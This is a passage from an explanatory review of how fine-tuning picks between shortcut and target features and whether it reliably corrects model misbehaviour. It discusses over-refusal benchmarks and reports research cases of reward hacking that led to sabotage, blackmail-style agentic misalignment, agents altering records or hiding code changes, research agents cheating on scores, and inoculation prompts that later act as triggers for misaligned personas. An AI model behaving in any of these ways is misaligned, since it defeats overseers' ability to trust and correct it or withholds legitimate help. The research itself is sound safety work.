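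The theory in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) is consistent with this. It derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the weak teacher's accuracy, and how well its confidence matches that accuracy, limit the student's performance. It also warns that training for too long makes the student overfit the weak labels. For problems with continuous outputs, it proves that, under certain assumptions, the student can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, though a student that copies its teacher perfectly gains nothing.

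Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, their large models probably did not represent a small language model's particular mistakes well, which made those mistakes hard to copy. Future models will be trained on much more human writing and will probably represent human opinions and errors well, so imitating a human labeller could be easy. Second, the large models' pre-training data included human-level answers to many tasks like the ones tested. Knowledge that goes beyond anything people have written might be harder to bring out.

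### When the easier route is missing

Elicitation and masking can both occur because the training data leave the model different options in each case. A single example can elicit an ability only if it rules out the alternatives, as the first answer did for the learner with eight rules. Lovering and colleagues' training sets without s-only sentences contain no such example, so the model's existing bias determines which feature it uses.

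A correct computer program contains hundreds of choices, and few simple rules would produce it. For a password-locked model, switching to the good answers it can already write is probably the easiest way to fit even one such demonstration. School maths problems with a reward for the exact answer are similar, since the wording of a problem rarely reveals the answer. Multiple-choice questions, by contrast, have only a few possible answers, so a pattern in the wording may be enough to pick the right one.

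An ideal learner choosing between the shortcut and the target would abandon the shortcut after one clear counterexample, but BERT sometimes needed many s-only sentences to do so.

How readily the model can already use the ability also matters. The password-locked models had already been trained on the whole task, and Qwen could already solve most of the school maths problems. BERT had the information it needed to assess "the judge followed the lawyer" correctly, but it still had to learn to use it this way, whereas it could use word overlap from the start.

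## What makes fine-tuning use the harder feature?

Developers who want a model to use the harder feature, such as who followed whom in the lawyer and judge example, have several options. The most common is to add training examples on which the easy feature fails. They can also make the harder feature easier to extract before fine-tuning, block the easy feature during training, or arrange the training so that the model gains little from learning the easy feature.

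### Adding counterexamples

Fine-tuning doesn't remove a shortcut if nothing in the data contradicts it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model with a component that reads the annotations in the corner of the image. These annotations help to predict the labels because they correlate with how common a disease is at each hospital. The model showed this behaviour on 123 images before full fine-tuning, and still showed it on 121 of them afterwards. The overall rate rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may entrench the shortcut, but the rise is only about two images.

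Counterexamples provide the missing evidence, but the model may not learn the target feature from them. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) tested this in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, using sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of a 2, and the targets were the same four that Lovering and colleagues used. They started with 200,000 sequences that had either both features or neither. They then added as many as 100,000 sequences with only the shortcut and as many as 100,000 with only the target, in a hundred combinations, and trained 1,191 small LSTMs.

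Adding s-only sequences improved accuracy on s-only sequences but had no clear effect on t-only ones. The regression coefficients were 0.37 and 0.03, and the second was not distinguishable from zero. T-only sequences improved t-only accuracy (0.46) and slightly reduced s-only accuracy (−0.14). The reason is easier to see from the rules that a model could be following:

| The model answers 1 if it finds | both | neither | s-only | t-only |
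|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shortcut | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| the shortcut and the target | right | right | right | wrong |
| the shortcut or the target | right | right | wrong | right |
| the target | right | right | right | right |

S-only examples can't rule out the second rule, and t-only examples can't rule out the third. Developers mostly add s-only examples, so t-only examples would usually be more informative. For the two hardest targets, adding s-only sequences eventually gave perfect accuracy on every group except t-only. These models had probably learned to detect the target in some cases but still answered 0 whenever the 2 was missing.

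A few counterexamples can also move a model from one wrong rule to another. When Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 t-only sequences, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on "both" and t-only sequences but stayed flat or fell on the other two groups. The models had probably just started to answer 1 more often whenever the 2 was missing. If they had begun to detect the target, the difference between how often they answered 1 on t-only and on "neither" sequences would have grown, but it didn't. Accuracy rose on all four groups only after the researchers added more t-only sequences. BERT's failure on passive sentences, after McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples, looks like a similar change of shortcut.

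How many counterexamples a model needs depends on the target. When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1, the LSTM learned the right rule even with 10,000 "both" sequences for every s-only one. It often failed when the target was two equal neighbours, even with as many s-only sequences as "both" sequences, and learned the right rule only if the data also contained very many t-only sequences. With ten t-only sequences or none, adding s-only sequences, however many, did not improve its accuracy on t-only sequences.

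t-only examples are often hard to produce. For the overlap heuristic, a simple template can generate any number of s-only pairs, in which the premise and hypothesis share words but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. A person probably has to write entailment pairs without shared words. Language also contains many shortcuts, so a sentence that avoids one may contain another, as with "ever".

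Jha and colleagues used a small network without pre-training and only one shortcut at a time, so the 1% figure may not apply to language models. Their practical advice probably still applies: a developer who tests only on examples like the ones added will overestimate the improvement, and an ordinary test set may hide losses on one group behind gains on another.

### Making the harder feature easier to extract

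Jha and colleagues suggest that making target features more extractable might work better than adding data. One way to make a feature more extractable is to train the model on an intermediate task that needs it, then fine-tune the model on the real task. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) compared many intermediate tasks for RoBERTa. Tasks that required complex reasoning and inference tended to help most.

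It is much less clear why some intermediate tasks helped. The study used probes to measure what the model had learned from each one. Scores on the syntax probes had little or no correlation with results on the final task. Scores on the probes for meaning correlated better, but the correlations were spread too widely to identify a particular skill. Final results also correlated strongly with scores on the two probing tasks most like RoBERTa's original pre-training. Some intermediate tasks may therefore have done worse because they made the model forget what it had learned in pre-training, regardless of what they taught it.

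None of this shows that making a feature more extractable leads a model to use it instead of a shortcut. To show that, a researcher would have to make one feature more extractable, confirm the change with MDL, keep the fine-tuning data the same, and check which feature the model then used. Lovering and colleagues proposed a test of this kind, but nobody seems to have published one.

Jain and colleagues' letter-counting experiment comes closest to testing whether a feature's extractability affects whether fine-tuning uses it. Models that had more practice counting *b* in pre-training could avoid the shortcut. Because the researchers controlled the amount of practice, this is causal evidence that earlier training affects which feature a model uses. But they didn't measure extractability, and more practice may have changed other things too. Hermann and colleagues' experiments are also causal,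 but they made the feature more prominent by enlarging the birds in the images, not by changing what the model had already learned.

Making the target feature easier to extract therefore probably leads a model to use it more, but may not always stop the model from switching to an easier feature. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks that had already learned to use a complex feature still shifted towards a much simpler one when it became available.

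### Blocking the easy feature

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which blocks an unwanted feature inside the model while it trains. The method has three steps:

1. Find directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept. This can involve training a sparse autoencoder and having a person work out what its features mean.
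2. During fine-tuning, remove the part of the activations that lies along those directions.
3. After training, stop removing it and run the model normally.

If *h* is the activation vector and *v* is an unwanted direction of length 1, the second step replaces *h* with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the later layers receive (0, 4). They receive zero in the first position however much h's first number changes, so gradient descent can't reduce the error by strengthening the feature along v and has to fit the labels some other way. Elazar and colleagues removed directions from BERT in much the same way, but after training, to test what the model used.

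The best reported result concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT reduced it about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. The paper also notes that CAFT requires training an autoencoder and interpreting its features separately for each model, and that nobody had tested the method across a wide range of models.

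Removing a direction worked less well on a different problem, the biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tried to prevent these biases by removing a direction in the middle layer throughout training, which reduced them modestly but left substantial bias in every model. The concept may also lie along other directions, or later layers may compute it again from what is left, so removing one direction doesn't guarantee that the model can't learn the feature.

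Developers can also hide the easy feature in the input, even without knowing what it is. *MaskTune* (2022) finds the parts of each image that mattered most to a trained classifier, masks them, and fine-tunes the classifier on the masked images. It uses a small learning rate and a single pass through the data, because more training made the classifier forget useful features. But if the classifier was relying on the target feature, masking hides that feature instead.

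### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the answers. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes the model, and then uses it without the instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, the finished model answered ordinary requests in English but still often used capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

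In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a spurious feature. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this correlation. Training with a statement that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment restored most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Similar statements about food or shoe size did much worse, so the effect depended on describing the right shortcut.

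In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programs that passed the visible test but failed others. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. It probably learned from these examples to follow instructions and write valid code without learning to cheat.

How well an inoculation prompt works depends a good deal on its wording. In an experiment on models that agree with a user's wrong answer, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user had solved the problem correctly. Replacing the word "Behave" with "Respond" made the method far less effective. In preliminary experiments, the protection also seemed to weaken with longer training.

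### Masking put to use

The proposed explanation for inoculation prompting closely resembles masking. In the two-weight model, the easy feature removes the error that would have trained the hard one. In inoculation prompting, the instruction acts as the easy feature. The model already tends to speak Spanish when told to, so the Spanish in the training answers causes little error, and training does little to make the model speak Spanish without the instruction. One difference is that a model usually learns a shortcut during fine-tuning, whereas here it can respond to the instruction from the start.

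Wichers and colleagues express this as a simple equation:

T_after − T_before = k × (T_data − T_prompt)

T_before and T_after measure how strongly the model shows a trait without the instruction, before and after training. T_data is the trait's level in the training answers, and T_prompt is how strongly the model shows the trait with the instruction before training. The factor *k* is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

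Suppose T_before is 10, T_data is 90 and *k* is 1. Training without an instruction raises the trait by 80 points, to 90. If an instruction brings the trait to 80 during training, training adds only 10 points to the original 10, so the trait ends at 20. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar result using probabilities. If 80% of the training answers have the trait, and an instruction raises the model's own rate from 1% to 50%, the gap training has to close falls from about 4.4 (ln(80/1)) to about 0.5 (ln(80/50)).

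Several tests support the explanation. If it is right, instructions that bring out the unwanted trait more strongly before training should better protect the model from learning it, and Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. The method should also backfire when an instruction brings out a trait the model is meant to learn. They trained a model on answers that were both playful and empathetic, with an instruction to be playful. Such an instruction also makes answers more empathetic, and the model failed to learn empathy as well.

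Tan and colleagues tested this more directly by changing how the model responded to an instruction. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when the prompt said "You are Bob" and in capitals when it said "You are Alice". Then they fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish text with one of these sentences in the prompt. "You are Bob" reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the learning of capitals.

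One result doesn't fit the equation. In the experiment on cheating programs, the model was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and none of the inoculation prompts made it cheat before fine-tuning. By the equation, the prompts should have given no protection, but they did. The model may have learned to follow the instruction early in fine-tuning, which the equation doesn't cover. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to produce it, perhaps because the model refused before fine-tuning.

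### The instruction becomes a trigger

If the instruction acts like a shortcut, the model should show the unwanted behaviour when something like the instruction appears again. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Conditional misalignment*. One of their datasets leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave his name as its own 31% of the time. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the models in most of the ten runs rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost 100% of the time with the training instruction. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates. With a different inoculation prompt, only instructions very close to it brought the persona back, so the size of the problem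 depends heavily on the wording.

The problem was smaller when the model's own answers served as training data. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on them. When given the same prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmless variants of the prompt produced no misaligned answers. In two other models, the problem grew as the training answers became less probable for the model being trained, as the explanation predicts. However, training one of them, Qwen3-32B, on its own answers didn't substantially help.

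*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most effective at bringing the behaviour back put the model into a state close to the one it was in during training. Activation similarity predicted a prompt's effectiveness better than text similarity did, but the evidence is correlational and comes from Qwen2.5 models.

Several recent variants try to make the trigger harder to hit:

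- *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English instruction with a newly learned token that users can't type. Naming the unwanted trait in English brought back 12% to 32% misaligned answers after the standard method, but at most 8% after this one. In one model family, OLMo, the method also lost part of the wanted behaviour.
- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) leaves the instruction out of some training examples. On average over six set-ups, this kept more of the wanted trait and let less of the unwanted one through, though not in every set-up.
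- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the method to an earlier stage of training. Cues such as "quarantine" still raised the misalignment score on familiar kinds of question from 0.21 to as much as 0.51.

*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that drawing inoculation prompts from a smaller set gives better protection against an unwanted habit. A single fixed instruction is an easier feature for the model to rely on than several different ones, so it may hide the habit more completely.

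### Learning several rules and choosing one

All of these methods end with one model that follows one rule. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead train a network to learn several rules that fit the labels, and then choose between them. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and a set of unlabelled examples in which the features don't always go together. On the bird photographs, it works as follows:

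1. Give one network two output layers, or heads, and train both to predict the training labels. The training photographs can all have matching birds and backgrounds.
2. At the same time, make the two heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs as statistically independent as possible.
3. Label a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most.
4. Keep the head that gets more of these right.

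The second step minimises mutual information, a measure of how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. Suppose the unlabelled set has equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. If both heads use the background, one prediction determines the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the second head always predicts the opposite of the first, because it still relies on the background. If one head uses the background and the other uses the bird, the mutual information is zero. Simply rewarding disagreement would not have ruled out a second head that always predicts the opposite of the first.

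DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group of the Waterbirds data when bird and background were perfectly correlated in training. Averaging two separately trained networks gave 34.8%. Choosing the better of the two gave only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. DivDis with 4 labels also beat last-layer retraining with 128 labels. On Shah and colleagues' pictures of digits and vehicles, DivDis scored over 75%, while other methods did no better than chance.

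The results on photographs of celebrities were much weaker. DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, while the best competing method reached 81.1% when its developers could tune it with labels for the shortcut. Without those labels, that method fell to 40.6%. Another limitation is that two heads can represent only two rules, so neither may be the target if the data contain many shortcuts.

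### What the trainer has to know

Most of these methods require developers to already know the spurious feature. Someone must suspect this feature before writing an s-only example or an inoculation prompt, and CAFT needs a person to recognise it among the model's features. Intermediate training instead requires them to know the target feature. DivDis doesn't need anyone to name either feature, but it works only if the unlabelled data contain cases where the two predict different labels.

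| Method | What it changes | What the trainer must know or have | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-only examples | evidence against the shortcut | the shortcut, and cases where it fails | for an easy target, one per 10,000 "both" examples was enough |
| T-only examples | evidence that the target is enough alone | the shortcut, and how to show the target without it | in large numbers, taught an LSTM the hardest target |
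| Intermediate task | extractability of the target | an ability that the task needs | better results on ordinary tasks, but no clear test against a shortcut |
| Last-layer retraining | weight given to features already encoded | the shortcut, labelled in a small balanced set | worst group on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9% |
| Concept ablation | access to the easy feature during training | which directions represent it | about ten times less emergent misalignment in two models |
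| Inoculation prompting | the need to learn the easy feature | how to describe it so that the model responds | recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shortcut in restaurant reviews |
| DivDis | the number of rules learned | unlabelled data where the features disagree, and a few labels | 82.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds, against 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble |

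## Can fine-tuning be relied on to correct undesired behaviour?

Fine-tuning often corrects undesired behaviour, and the correction sometimes extends well beyond the training examples. But a corrected model may be following a shortcut instead of the intended rule, which shows only in cases where the two lead to different behaviour. Refusal training is a good example because its two kinds of error, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones, are easy to describe and researchers have measured both.

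### Refusal as a choice between two features

Developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests mostly by training them on conversations in which the assistant refuses such requests and answers ordinary ones. The target feature is that complying would cause harm. A likely spurious feature is wording typical of harmful chat requests, such as alarming words or a blunt demand for instructions.

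| Group | Would cause harm | Worded like a harmful chat request | Correct response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | yes | yes | refuse | A chat user asks how to poison a neighbour. |
| neither | no | no | comply | A chat user asks for a bread recipe. |
| s-only | no | yes | comply | A programmer asks how to kill a process. |
| t-only | yes | no | refuse | A user tells an assistant with trading tools to place an order without the required approval. |

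Refusing to help the programmer is an s-only error, which researchers call over-refusal. Placing the unapproved order is a t-only error. A model that relies on wording alone makes both errors, but one that refuses only requests that both sound harmful and are harmful makes just the t-only error. Testing that model only on alarming prompts can't reveal this error.

### Harmless questions that sound alarming

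The best-known test of over-refusal is *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger and colleagues. It contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that prompts with phrases such as "kill a process" have unsafe counterparts, so a model has to recognise the intent behind the words. A response that only offers an alternative counts as a refusal, such as suggesting that someone decorate a piñata when they asked about smashing it.

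*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that after safety training with a fixed refusal for harmful requests, a model refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 76.0% of its unsafe ones. If the model had relied on alarming words alone, the two rates should have been much more similar. The gap suggests that it used something closer to the target feature. But it still refused some safe prompts and complied with about a quarter of the unsafe ones. These rates come from a single training set-up, and GPT-4o decided which responses were refusals.

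*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest to 580 prompts of 12 types and marks the words in each that might trigger a refusal. It also adds multi-turn conversations, because a model may fail to consider the context.

XSTest covers the s-only and "both" groups, so a developer who reduces over-refusal and checks the result on XSTest may leave every t-only error in place.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

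T-only errors are easiest to find in agents (models that act through tools such as a payment system or a web browser), because a harmful instruction to an agent can look like routine office work.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law to five open models. Each request had a plain chat version and matching versions in which the model had tools. A program flagged a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected health data or left a required approval blank. Their main measure is

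divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, so its divergence was 52%. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives the same rate for requests the model did *not* refuse in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
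|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Refusal carried over to some extent, since every model made fewer unsafe tool calls on requests it had refused in chat, but the difference was small for Qwen3-14B. Command R looks safest partly because it seldom used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

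Safety reminders in the system prompt cut the divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. The models could evidently recognise more harm than they acted on. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that work with images.

These results show that refusal often fails to carry over, but they don't identify the cue the models rely on. The tool versions of the requests named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cleaner test, a money-transfer task in which the prompts and policies stay identical and only access to the tools changes.

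Gupta and colleagues also found a direction in the models' activations that separates harmful from harmless chat prompts, and measured how strongly it was active when the models had tools. This refusal signal was weaker than in chat in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its chat level eliminated between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most models the majority remained, so the weaker signal is only part of the explanation. Where an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no tool call at all rather than a safer one.

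### Can text training change what an agent does?

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models harmful requests along with a link to a relevant web page, and recorded whether the models fetched the page. In a third of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

They then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of this training data contained a tool call. On 296 new harmful requests, the rate of page fetching fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in three models. These models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of harmless requests, so they hadn't simply stopped using the tool.

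Training on text can therefore change what an agent does, but it caused problems in the other four models. Two of them stopped fetching pages for harmless requests too, one began to repeat tool-call tokens, and one lost a fair amount of its ordinary tool use. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with the same settings, so some of these failures might have come from settings that didn't suit the model.

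In another experiment, they replaced parts of the harmful requests with neutral phrases. Replacing the requested action, such as "explain how to produce", changed the rate of page fetching by 19 points on average, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. The models therefore don't seem to react to alarming topics alone. However, replacing the action changes the words as well as the meaning, so a model that responds to particular verbs could produce the same result.

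### Safety training that stayed in the chat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. They gave a pre-trained model information about such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, which it could solve by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including attempts at sabotage.

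They then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. More varied safety training worked better, and so did inoculation prompting. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute have since studied the effect outside Anthropic's production training, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

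Nobody measured how easily the model could learn "this is a chat" or "this would cause harm", so the claim that it learned the first because it was easier is an inference. Chat format also differs from the shortcuts in earlier experiments because, if every training example is a chat, the format can't predict which requests to refuse. The format could still be a condition of the rule the model learned, since "behave well" and "behave well in chats" fit all the examples equally well. Only examples from outside chats can distinguish the two rules. The benefit of more varied training is consistent with this account, but it doesn't show that the chat-only rule was easier to learn.

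Anthropic has given a simpler explanation for a similar failure in its released models. Its tests for "agentic misalignment" give a model working as an agent the chance to do something harmful, such as blackmail. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the vast majority of the alignment training for Claude 4 consisted of chat data without any tool use. This had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat, but not for the agentic tests. Anthropic considered whether faulty rewards had taught the behaviour, and concluded that it came largely from the pre-trained model and that later training had failed to discourage it. In a longer account of the work, Anthropic describes the model as reverting to its "pretraining prior" where the safety training had gaps. On this view, the model had too little evidence about how to behave as an agent, and the failure doesn't require an easier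 feature to have hidden a harder one.

The gap isn't inevitable, even when the fine-tuning data are simple chats. Anthropic also tested adding a stage of training on a specification, a document describing how the model should behave, before the usual alignment fine-tuning. In a toy experiment, models were trained on different specifications and then fine-tuned on identical data about cheese preferences. Each model adopted the values in its own specification and expressed them in unrelated areas such as art and transport. In a more realistic experiment, models that had the extra stage before fine-tuning on single-turn conversations behaved better in complex agentic settings.

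This resembles the experiment that Lovering and colleagues proposed, and it is good evidence that earlier training affects which rule a model adopts when several fit the data. But Anthropic didn't measure extractability, so the result doesn't show that the specification worked by making the intended values easier to learn.

### What preference training left in place

Even a successful correction may leave the unwanted ability inside the network. An influential early example is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Lee, Bai and colleagues. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one not, and minimises

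loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives a text, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, y⁺ is the non-toxic text and y⁻ is the toxic one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls whenever the toxic text becomes less likely relative to the non-toxic one. It doesn't reward the model for losing the ability to write toxic text, and the error signal shrinks as the gap between the two texts grows.

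Lee and colleagues trained the model on about 6,000 such pairs. Its toxicity score on prompts designed to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. These weights included the vectors they had identified as promoting toxic words, which were now less active. Small changes across the model's layers had moved its activations away from the patterns that trigger those vectors. Reactivating the vectors made the model toxic again.

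Later work has confirmed that DPO barely changes the weights, but has revised the explanation of how it reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took the toxic neurons' average activations after DPO and inserted them into the original model. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, this should have reproduced most of the reduction in toxicity. Doing this for the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced about 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, and only 2% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

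The rest of DPO's effect came from small shifts across the network. About half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and half moved towards it, with a net reduction in toxicity. When Yang and colleagues inserted the activations of four much broader groups of neurons, including some that oppose toxicity, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model.

The network kept its ability to produce toxic text, as Lee and colleagues found, but DPO did much more than bypass a few toxic components. A developer therefore can't confirm this kind of correction by checking whether a few neurons have become less active. Both studies measured how models continue toxic prompts, which is simpler than deciding when to refuse a request.

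### When the easier rule is the broader one

In the examples so far, the correction was narrower than the developers wanted. Fine-tuning can also teach a rule much broader than the training data. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) showed this by fine-tuning models on insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a model trained only on such code can endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny. "Write insecure code" and "behave badly" both fit the data, and the model partly learns the second.

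Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) that a model learns to be misaligned across many subjects more easily than on one subject alone. They could get a model to learn only the narrow behaviour by penalising changes to its answers on other subjects. But the general solution fitted the training data better and was more robust when they disturbed it.

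Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried another way of finding a narrow solution. They varied the learning rate during training to look for a model that fitted the bad examples just as well but behaved better on other questions. They found no clear case. This is consistent with training strongly favouring the general solution, though they acknowledge that their learning-rate schedules may not have reached meaningfully different solutions.

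How far misbehaviour spreads after fine-tuning depends more on the task than on the subject. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad answers from 12 combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model trained to tutor badly in one subject often tutored badly in the others, but was less likely to write bad critiques. In a separate experiment with artificial data, misbehaviour spread further when the model had already learned the task well.

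*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still have not settled why models generalise so broadly from narrow fine-tuning data, and that measured misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same outputs.

Ease of learning can also help developers correct a model. When Askin and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on good answers from a single combination of subject and task, misalignment usually fell to nearly zero across a wide range of other prompts. It made little difference which combination they used. If good behaviour is easy for a chat model to return to, a narrow set of corrective examples can be enough to correct its behaviour broadly.

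Recovery after fine-tuning can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, but the length of the answers explained most of this. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Answer length in the corrective data was the kind of easy feature that can hide a harder one.

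### Corrections that generalised

The broadest recent evidence in favour of fine-tuning is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026). They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would correct ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The agents could train each small open model for about half an hour on a single GPU and weren't allowed to use answers from a stronger model.

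Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which favours improvement on every benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and none on the other, the ordinary average is 45%, but the geometric mean is zero. A method that closes 45% on both scores 45% on either measure. The benchmarks present the failure in different forms, which for jailbreaks were an added string of characters, a role-play and a rewording of the request. A method that exploits a surface feature of one benchmark therefore gains little.

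The highest-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced the failures in nearly all comparisons under Petri, an automated audit that tries to draw out bad behaviour from a model in conversations of up to five turns. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the improvements did not generalise. Variety in the evidence evidently mattered, as it did for MacDiarmid and colleagues.

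In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% for alignment under Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. That is a large effect for so little data. However, the search used Petri to choose between solutions, so the score is weaker evidence of generalisation than the held-out results for the small models.

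Chen and colleagues studied failures that people had already identified and built tests for. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced a method they reported. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues warn more generally that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by choosing tasks with clear measurements, so their success may not extend to work that is harder to supervise.

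### What a correction has to show

A correction needs to pass tests on cases that the training data do not settle. One set of tests should use t-only cases, in which the behaviour would be wrong but the usual cue is absent. For refusal, these are harmful requests that look like ordinary work. The test has to record what the model does as well as what it writes. It should also include harmless requests of the same form. Otherwise a model that has stopped using its tools would get a perfect safety score, as two of Nawal and colleagues' models nearly could have.

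A model that makes no errors in 300 independent tests could still have a true error rate of about 1% on similar cases, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, it would make about 100 errors in 10,000 such cases.

The correction also has to work in settings that nobody used to design it. Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmark is a good example of how to test this, but new settings can reveal problems that existing benchmarks don't cover. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but a later exploration of simulated deployments found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Good results on a well-known test are therefore weak evidence that a correction works elsewhere once developers have worked on that test directly.

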